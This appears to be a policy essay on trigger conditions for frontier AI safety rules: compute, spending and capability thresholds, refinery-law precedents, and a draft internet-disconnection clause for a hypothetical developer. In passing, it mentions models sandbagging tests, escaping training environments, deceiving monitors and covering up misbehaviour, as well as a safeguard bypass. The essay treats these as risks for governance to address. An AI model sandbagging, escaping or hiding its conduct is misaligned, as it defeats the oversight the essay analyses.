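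External deployment is easy to observe, and a trigger set there would take effect before the public can misuse the model. But it would come too late for most of what can go wrong inside the company. A strict rule triggered by external deployment could also encourage a developer to use its most capable models only internally.

### Changes after release

A change to a deployed system can be anything from a corrected spelling mistake in the model's instructions to a new tool that lets it run code. A rule that treated these alike would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) therefore propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

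| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on a group of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses to do, or a dangerous ability it didn't have before | Fully re-evaluate the model, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
| Drift | The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
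| Component | A change to the system around the model, such as its instructions, safety filters, tools or computing budget | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative. They don't try to settle which behaviours matter or how to calibrate drift, so a regulator would have to settle both questions before using the scheme.

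The component trigger suits frequent changes because a provider knows when it has altered a filter and can log the change with little effort. It also covers changes that don't affect the model's weights, which a count of training operations misses. The drift trigger could reveal changes that the provider didn't declare, but the amount of drift is a poor measure of danger. A model might drift a long way just because it starts answering in shorter sentences, or become much better at hacking while answering nearly every prompt in the set as it did before.

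None of the three duties requires a provider to hold back a risky new tool until the re-evaluation is complete. A regulator that wanted this would have to add the requirement.

Abraham and Bucknall also examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. Only two companies flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. One person scored the companies, although a co-author audited the evidence.

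Six of the nine companies also have terms of use that restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking, so an outsider checking for drift might have to break a contract. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, and they warn that a company could tune its model to the official prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Secret or rotating prompts would make this harder but wouldn't rule it out.

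The scheme is for models that customers reach through a company's servers. It wouldn't apply to Developer A's training environments.

### Regulating the company

A trigger can also depend on who the developer is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. The trigger might be a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

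Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons for regulating the whole company rather than individual models. Modern AI systems combine more than one model with other software, and their abilities increasingly depend on the computing power used to run them, so regulators can learn less from a single model's properties than they used to. Some risks also have little to do with any model's properties. A company might handle its secret research methods carelessly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system. And since experts still disagree about how large the risks are, Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation for now is to help policymakers find out, which is easier if the rules cover everything the company does. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because their risky products change quickly.

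They also argue that model thresholds go out of date. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that computation gets cheaper, so the bill would in time cover many models far from the frontier. Legislators responded by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

That amendment solves one problem, but it means the bill will cover less as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and the bill would no longer cover it, even though the resulting model would be just as capable. This is fine if the world has learned to defend itself against such models by then, but a regulator can't determine that from the price of a training run.

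A spending trigger deals well with the main problem in Developer A's letter. A company that spends billions on AI research stays covered whether or not it has a run planned, and it can't avoid the rules by calling the next run an extension of the last one. Spending is also a better test than revenue, because a research company might spend $2 billion a year before selling anything.

Companies could still manipulate a spending threshold. If it were $1 billion per calendar year, a company could split a $1.6 billion project evenly across two years and stay below it in both. Counting spending over any 12 consecutive months would catch the project if the company spent most of the money around New Year. The company could also book research costs under another heading, but auditors might notice.

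The more serious objection is that spending is only weakly related to danger. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distilling a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out duties based on models, but want them to be a smaller part of a law that covers the company. They also leave open how strict the law should be. Ball's later draft of a federal law, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, uses annual research spending to trigger a duty to disclose safety practices. It deliberately leaves the development of the technology unregulated.

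A spending trigger determines who has a duty, but often not when they must carry it out. That doesn't matter for a continuous duty, such as keeping training environments secure. For a duty carried out only once, a regulator can add a calendar date, which everyone can see and no developer can bring about or prevent. Lawmakers can still change the date, as the EU did for high-risk systems. Because a date doesn't depend on how dangerous AI systems are, it suits existing hazards better than abilities that may appear next year or in ten years.

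### Compute or capability?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that the developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before the run ends, and usually before it begins. The EU's notification rule relies on this. A regulator can also check the figure against records of chips and electricity without running the model, so the model can't lower it the way it might lower a test score by recognising the test and deliberately doing badly.

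Supporters of capability thresholds reply that training compute is only a rough sign of danger, and that safety duties should depend on the danger itself. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. A fixed compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover a model trained with that smaller amount, but a capability threshold would. A capability threshold would also exempt a large model that had no dangerous abilities.

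But a test measures an ability only after the model has acquired it. It can also understate what the model can do, because the evaluators might not know the best way to prompt the model or might not think to test for the ability at all. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 22 November that it hadn't been obvious in advance when earlier models would gain their abilities, and that OpenAI might not be testing for the next ones.

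He uses mathematics as an example of how quickly an ability can arrive. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a better model, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another. A safety margin helps only if there are early signs, and OpenAI seems to have had little warning even though it was testing for the right ability.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects capability thresholds as the main way to slow development. He prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks disputes over which ones to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap avoids many of those disputes because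 it applies all the time, whatever the models can do. But a regulator would still have to separate research from other uses of the same chips, and a cap wouldn't require any particular safeguard.

### Perplexity as a compromise

Pachocki proposed perplexity, which falls somewhere between compute and capability. It measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't trained on. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

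The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. The percentages below assume natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
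| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

A developer can track perplexity during pretraining, long before it tests the finished model for dangerous abilities. Unlike compute, perplexity also reflects better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who for that reason considered it a much better guide than compute alone, but wasn't sure it was the right measure for slowing development.

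But Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses. Companies use different training data and test sets, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task, and letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without changing its score. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that gains from training after pretraining may not appear in the measurement either. If Developer A's next run consisted of RL on an existing model, the pretraining score could stay the same while the model became much better at hacking.

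Outsiders also can't repeat tests on OpenAI's private code. Perplexity could become a useful early warning if companies agreed on a common test set, but a regulator can't yet use it to compare two developers.

### What the newest proposals leave open

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei and OpenAI each published proposals that depend on triggers. Amodei wants legislation, and his first principle would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. The government could block training, or internal or external deployment, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

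He also proposes a waiting period to stop AI from improving itself too quickly. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

Much depends on how an agency defines "significantly", which Amodei leaves undefined. Suppose a company finishes a new version of its model every week, each 2% better than the last on some agreed scale. No single version is significantly better than its predecessor, but after ten weeks the model has improved by 22%. An agency could account for this cumulative improvement by comparing each version with the last model that completed the waiting period.

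Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The delays would presumably be shorter if the rule applied only to large improvements. Lifland considers the proposal a good first step but wants a longer wait.

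To slow frontier AI development more generally, Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency set those thresholds and suggests no values himself. That is reasonable in an early outline, but people mostly disagree about where to set capability thresholds and how to test whether a model has passed them.

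OpenAI wants common standards for all developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards to progress beyond "successive capability thresholds". They would use perplexity alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

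Pachocki's essay makes that condition a little more concrete. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But Altman and Brockman don't specify the first threshold. OpenAI forecasts that new abilities may appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but it doesn't propose that range as a limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

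Requiring safeguards at successive thresholds has a clear advantage over using a single threshold, because researchers who discover at the first that their monitoring works badly can change the conditions for the second. This helps only if models can't pass both thresholds before anybody has learned from the first.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, starts from the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing development would do more good than harm. If slowing it becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

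This is milder than a ban and leaves the company something useful to do with its staff and chips. But Fist and colleagues give no figure for the thresholds and don't say how strong the encouragement would be. A good figure would be hard to choose. Anthropic's own policy, for instance, treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a danger sign. If an agency measured progress over six months, it could confirm a doubling only after developers had made what used to be a year's worth of progress.

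Fist and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare now, partly by collecting more information about what happens inside companies. They point to two bills in the US Congress. The FRONTIER Act (July 2026) would require periodic confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) would require reports about certain internal models, including any that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially accelerate or automate AI development. Read literally, "when unprompted" could exclude a model that automates research only because staff tell it to.

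### Can two triggers repair each other's faults?

A regulator could use an early trigger that is easy to check, followed by a capability trigger that tracks danger better. Amodei proposed a version of this in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), models above a compute threshold would face mandatory outside tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block deployment based on the results.

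A made-up example shows what such a combination can and can't fix. Suppose developers build 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. Nine of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones exceed the compute threshold. Regardless of a model's size, tests detect a dangerous one 80% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5% of the time.

| When strict safeguards become due | Dangerous models covered, out of 10 | Harmless models covered, out of 90 | Models that need testing |
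|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 9 | 40 | 0 |
| Test result alone | 8 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Both | 7.2 | 2 | 49 |
| Either | 9.8 | 42.5 | 51 |

Requiring both triggers saves a lot of testing and nearly eliminates unnecessary safeguards, but it covers fewer dangerous models than either trigger alone. It misses dangerous models below the compute threshold, which are never tested, and those that pass the tests by mistake. Letting either trigger suffice covers almost every dangerous model but requires strict safeguards for nearly half of the harmless ones.

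A regulator can get a better result by attaching different measures to the two triggers. It could require cheap measures, such as isolating the training environment and protecting the weights, at the compute threshold, which would cover nine of the ten dangerous models. It could wait for the test results before requiring expensive ones. If a test missed a dangerous ability, a model above the threshold would still have the basic protections.

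An early trigger also improves the timing, but only if the developer has to start preparing when it occurs. Suppose pretraining takes 16 weeks, and a test at the end reveals a dangerous ability that calls for Developer A's 26-week security upgrade. If Developer A starts the upgrade after the test, the finished model goes without it for 26 weeks. Starting when pretraining begins cuts the gap to ten weeks. To close it, Developer A would have to start ten weeks before pretraining or keep the model out of use until the upgrade was ready.

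Using company spending as the early trigger would fix another fault, because every model from a large developer, including small distilled ones, would then need at least a light test. The trigger would still miss a dangerous model from a small company. A regulator could keep the power to designate such a model individually, as the European Commission can, but someone would have to notice the model first.

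A regulator doesn't need a capability trigger for Developer A's internet connection. The rule could cover the company based on its spending and set a calendar date for the disconnection.

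## How should a trigger condition be written and checked?

After choosing a trigger, a regulator or investigator has to word it so that a developer can't easily avoid it through interpretation. Refinery safety offers a precedent. After the fatal explosion at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, the CSB listed events that would each oblige a company to consider safer designs. California law combines a similar list with fixed dates.

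### The refinery list and California's rule

In May 2014, the CSB asked the EPA to have this analysis "automatically triggered" whenever a plant builds a new process, rebuilds a unit, makes a significant repair, makes any change that goes through a safety review, or investigates an incident. The CSB also listed every process hazard analysis, a regular study of what could go wrong in part of a plant. With an automatic trigger, no manager has to decide whether to consider a safer design.

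The EPA's 2024 rule requires certain refineries and chemical plants to consider safer designs during hazard analyses, but not whenever they change a process or investigate an incident. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) accepted this as an alternative to the broader requirement it had recommended. Companies repeat these analyses every five years, so a company that alters a unit soon after an analysis could wait almost five years before it has to consider a safer design for that unit.

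California adopted more of the list. The CSB had sent the state a very similar one in 2013, after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond led about 15,000 people to seek medical treatment. Under the state's rule, which took effect in October 2017, a refinery must do the analysis when it proposes a "major change", when it designs a new process, and for recommendations that concern a possible or actual major incident. The CSB noted that this left out smaller changes and incidents, but decided in 2018 that the rule met the list's overall intent.

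The rule also sets deadlines for existing processes, which might otherwise go years without an event that triggers an analysis. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* required companies to analyse at least half of their existing processes within three years and the rest within five (by October 2022), even if a refinery had changed nothing. They must then repeat each analysis at least every five years.

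Three other provisions would suit an AI clause:

- Before hazardous material enters a new process, a review must confirm that the company has done the required analyses and has implemented or resolved the recommendations.
- Each accepted recommendation gets a completion date and a responsible person. Fixes that don't require a shutdown are due within 18 months of an incident investigation, or 30 months of most other analyses.
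- A company that misses a deadline must have adequate interim safeguards, write down its reasons and a new timetable, and make both available to the affected workers.

The weakest deadline is for fixes that require a shutdown, which are due at the next regularly scheduled maintenance shutdown, with no limit in months. A company can also miss any of these deadlines if it shows in writing that meeting it is infeasible, and the rule's definition of "feasible" includes economic factors.

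### When is a change "major"?

The current definition of a major change includes new equipment and any alteration that creates a hazard or worsens an existing one. The oil industry has complained that this definition is vague and covers even trivial changes, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025), new equipment or an alteration would count as major only if the plant then operated outside its established safe limits.

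Suppose a refinery replaces a pipe with one made of weaker steel but keeps the temperature and pressure the same. This is a major change under the current definition because it makes the hazard worse, but it wouldn't be one under the proposed definition because the plant stays within its safe limits, which the company itself documents. This would be a serious gap, since the accidents at Tesoro and Chevron both involved steel that the process had damaged.

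But the industry is right that "worsens an existing hazard" has no lower limit, so a valve that closes slightly more slowly might qualify. A measured limit is easier to apply than a definition based on the hazard, but it is also easier to evade. Compute thresholds for AI have much the same advantage and drawback compared with capability thresholds.

### The parts of a sound clause

The cases so far suggest nine parts. Each prevents a different failure.

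| Part | What can go wrong without it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event | The developer gives the work another name | California's definition of a major change |
| A rule for adding up related work | The developer divides a large job into small ones | California treats connected vessels as one process |
| Advance notice | The investigator learns of the work after it starts | The EU's two-week notification |
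| A hold point | The work starts before the measure is ready | California's review before start-up |
| Interim protection | The hazard continues while everyone waits | California's interim safeguards |
| A backstop date | The event never happens, so the measure never falls due | California's deadlines for existing plant |
| Named evidence | The developer reports the measure complete too early | The documents that Didion promised the CSB |
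| A person who decides | Nobody settles a dispute, or the developer settles it alone | The CSB's board votes on every closure |
| A rule for reopening | The hazard returns after the investigator closes the file | The EU can reopen cases that ended in binding commitments |

Interim protection is easy to forget because negotiations mostly concern the final measure. The CSB's temporary recommendation to the EPA after the Tesoro explosion was an exception. In *Statement by CSB Chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso*, the chairman urged the EPA to act on it "without delay".

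California's definition of a process also includes processes under partial or unplanned shutdown, so the operator of a unit that has stopped unexpectedly can't claim that the rule no longer applies. Developer A's training environments may be idle too, but someone could resume work in them within hours.

### A first draft for Developer A

Suppose the investigator is willing to accept a short deferral, on terms that Developer A signs in December 2026. A first draft might read:

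1. Developer A will disconnect its training environments from the internet before it starts any training that takes a model above 10^25 FLOP.
2. The total includes every stage of the model's training, whenever it took place.
3. Developer A will tell the investigator at least 30 days before this training starts.
4. The training may not start until the investigator has confirmed the disconnection in writing.
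5. Until then, no model that can run code or use tools may work in these environments.
6. Developer A will disconnect the environments by 31 March 2027 even if it has no training planned.
7. As evidence, Developer A will supply a list of all remaining network connections, its records of large computing jobs, and the results of a test in which AI agents try to break out.
8. A named executive is responsible for the work. The investigator decides whether item 1 covers a particular run.
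9. The investigator will close the file after confirming the disconnection, and reopen it if Developer A gives notice of new training.

The 10^25 FLOP figure is convenient because Developer A already has to estimate that total for the EU. Item 5 makes the deferral fair because it removes most of the present hazard while the company prepares. If the company also put the clause in its published safety framework, California could enforce it.

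### Five tests

Developer A plans to start a new pretraining run on 1 March 2027 and gives notice on 30 January. It disconnects the environments and prepares to test the disconnection by having AI agents attack them. But item 5 prohibits any model from running code there until the investigator has confirmed the disconnection, and the investigator can't confirm it without the results of that test. The draft therefore needs an exception that lets the agents run code in the environments for this test.

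With that exception, the clause works. If the agents find a way out through a logging service on 20 February and the repair takes three weeks, the clause delays pretraining until around 13 March instead of delaying the safety measure.

Developer A could still object that a slow investigator might hold up a run for months. CSB staff have 270 days to evaluate a response, which no AI company would accept. The investigator should have ten working days, after which an assessor both sides named in advance takes over. The run should not go ahead automatically if the deadline passes, because an overworked investigator would then provide no protection.

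**More RL on an old base.** Developer A adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of RL to a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The model's total compute was already above 10^25 FLOP, so the new training doesn't "take" it above that threshold, and the draft, read literally, doesn't cover the run. Item 2 does add up the compute from each stage correctly. The clause should cover any training of a model whose total compute will be above 10^25 FLOP when the training ends.

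The new wording also covers a minor adjustment to a model's tone. Requiring thirty days' notice for that would be absurd, so notice of individual runs should be required only until the investigator has confirmed the disconnection. After that, a monthly list is enough. A small distilled model might stay below 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but item 5 applies to models of any size.

Developer A hires a contractor to train its model in the contractor's data centre. The draft applies only to "its training environments", so the contractor's environments can stay online. California's refinery rule requires refineries to check and document that their contractors carry out their safety duties. Developer A should be similarly responsible for anyone who trains a model on its behalf or from its weights, and its contracts should give the investigator access.

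If Developer A starts no training run within twelve months, the backstop still makes it disconnect its environments by 31 March 2027, and the investigator closes the file in April. In September, a team reconnects one environment to test an existing model. Because this isn't training, Developer A doesn't have to give notice and the file stays closed, even though the company is back in the situation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The duty therefore has to require developers to stay disconnected, and any restored connection should reopen the file.

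Developer A wants to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that it says is only for safety research, to study whether RL teaches a model to deceive its monitors. The draft covers this run because it has no exemption for good purposes. It shouldn't have one, because a model trained for safety research can escape like any other. Disconnecting the environments takes only days, so worthwhile research would lose little time. The exception for testing the disconnection must also be narrow, or the company could describe almost any work as a test.

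The revised items read:

- Item 1: Before anyone trains a model for Developer A or from its weights, Developer A will make sure that the environments used have no connection to the internet. This applies if the model's total will be above 10^25 FLOP when the training ends.
- Item 3: Developer A will give 30 days' notice of each run until the investigator has confirmed the disconnection, and a monthly list of runs after that.
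- Item 5: Until the investigator confirms the disconnection, no model that can run code or use tools may work in these environments. The only exception is a test of the disconnection itself. It may last up to 14 days and may not change any model's weights, and staff must watch it and be able to stop it immediately.
- Item 8: A named executive is responsible for the work, including work by contractors. The investigator decides within ten working days whether item 1 covers a run and whether the evidence is sufficient. If the investigator is late, the named assessor decides. The training waits for the decision.
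- Item 9: The environments stay disconnected until the investigator agrees otherwise in writing. The investigator will reopen the file if anyone restores a connection, if Developer A misses a notice, or if a model escapes again.

### How an outsider could learn of a run

Even the revised clause depends on someone telling the investigator about a run or a restored connection. Notification by the developer is the cheapest method and gives the earliest warning, but it doesn't help if the developer decides the clause doesn't apply and says nothing. If a named executive signs each monthly list, even when it shows no runs, that executive would at least find it harder to claim later that nobody had considered whether the clause applied.

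An independent auditor can compare the lists with the company's computing records to find runs the company didn't report, though usually only after they have started. California's rule requires refineries to audit their own compliance only every three years and doesn't require an outside auditor, though state inspectors can ask for any safety document at any time. Developer A's auditor should come at least every quarter, since a run can finish within months.

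Employees are often the first to know; an engineer who reconnects a cluster, for example, knows about it that day. California's refineries must let workers, including contractors' workers, report hazards anonymously and must answer written reports within 30 days. AI staff may be more reluctant to speak. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could deter others. Developer A could reduce the problem by promising in writing that telling the investigator about a run or a connection never breaches confidentiality.

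Companies that rent out computing power could also notify the investigator whenever a customer uses 10^25 FLOP. A customer that rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of their capacity would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach that total in about two weeks. But the provider's billing records wouldn't necessarily show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, and a developer with its own data centres has no provider to report it.

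### What embedded evaluators could see in 2026

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they might notice a new training run without anyone reporting it. But their access varied widely in 2026, even for the same evaluator.

METR did more of this work than most. METR's *Updates* list several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and an account, published in March, of one staff member's three-week attack on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR also assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

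A reviewer who works from a company's report sees mainly what the company chooses to provide. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. A review like this can test an argument about known models but is unlikely to reveal a training run that the company left out.

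METR and Redwood Research had closer access during their review of OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary of it. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material.

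In October, Anthropic offered METR the widest known access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that METR's researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

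Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing other significant business ties of this kind.

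In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company's programme, which it announced on 16 November with four organisations, was narrower:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is assessing misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. It had proposed a broader survey.
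- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under Apollo's published terms, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, according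 to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Companies have reason to be careful because an evaluator might take their secrets to a rival or be hacked. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

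The OpenAI programme would be a poor way to discover that Developer A had started a run. METR's initial assessment covers one RL run that OpenAI and METR have agreed on, so a second run might not be covered at all. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI is keeping its own safety commitments. METR's position at Anthropic is more promising, because employees can mention a new run in conversation and METR can publish without permission.

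Skilled evaluators can also run out of time. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a method that bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for any request. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version before release. Developer A's investigator should therefore check the environments in the exact configuration the run will use.

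Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. For Developer A's clause, an evaluator would need only the list of jobs on the company's clusters, the network settings, permission to talk to any employee, and the right to announce that the trigger has occurred. None of this requires copies of the weights or details of the training methods, so Developer A would have much less reason to refuse. The job list and network logs should be stored where the company's models can't alter them, because METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up their own misbehaviour.

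Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Until the law does, the company decides how much evaluators can see, and it may not invite back those who complain too strongly.

### Keeping the clause up to date

A common objection to detailed clauses is that they go out of date. As training methods improve, a growing number of dangerous runs will fall below the 10^25 figure in item 1. The usual remedies are to let a regulator amend the clause, schedule reviews of it, or give it an expiry date.

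Amending a rule can take years. The Western States Petroleum Association sued over California's refinery rule in 2019. In May 2020 it petitioned the state to drop the words about worsening an existing hazard (Nelmida, *Board Staff Evaluation*, 2021). The lawsuit was settled in 2024, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state published its proposed amendment in November 2025, held a hearing in January 2026, and still listed the change as a proposal in August. California amended its parallel accident prevention rule for refineries sooner, after CalEPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) limited a new definition of "major change" to refineries.

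AI models go through several generations in seven years. But the original definition stayed in the rule throughout, which is the main advantage of relying on amendment. The case also shows that an amendment can weaken a trigger as well as modernise it. The state's standards board said that doing nothing would lead to more litigation and could put the whole rule at risk.

A scheduled review at least makes someone look at the trigger's wording, and six months would be a sensible interval for AI. But if the reviewers disagree or are busy, the old text stays, however outdated it is.

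An expiry date forces a decision, but its effect depends on what expires. If Developer A's duty to stay disconnected ended after a year, the company could escape it by delaying the renewal talks. The company would have good reason to attend those talks on time if its permission to ignore smaller runs expired instead. Letting the permission expire isn't foolproof, as Boeing's late exemption from the crew-alert deadline showed.

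Developer A's clause can combine the three. The duty to stay disconnected has no end date. The investigator reviews the 10^25 figure every six months and can change it with 30 days' notice and published reasons. If the investigator hasn't renewed the figure after a year, it lapses and item 1 covers training of any size. By then Developer A should have been offline for months, so the stricter rule would be very little burden.
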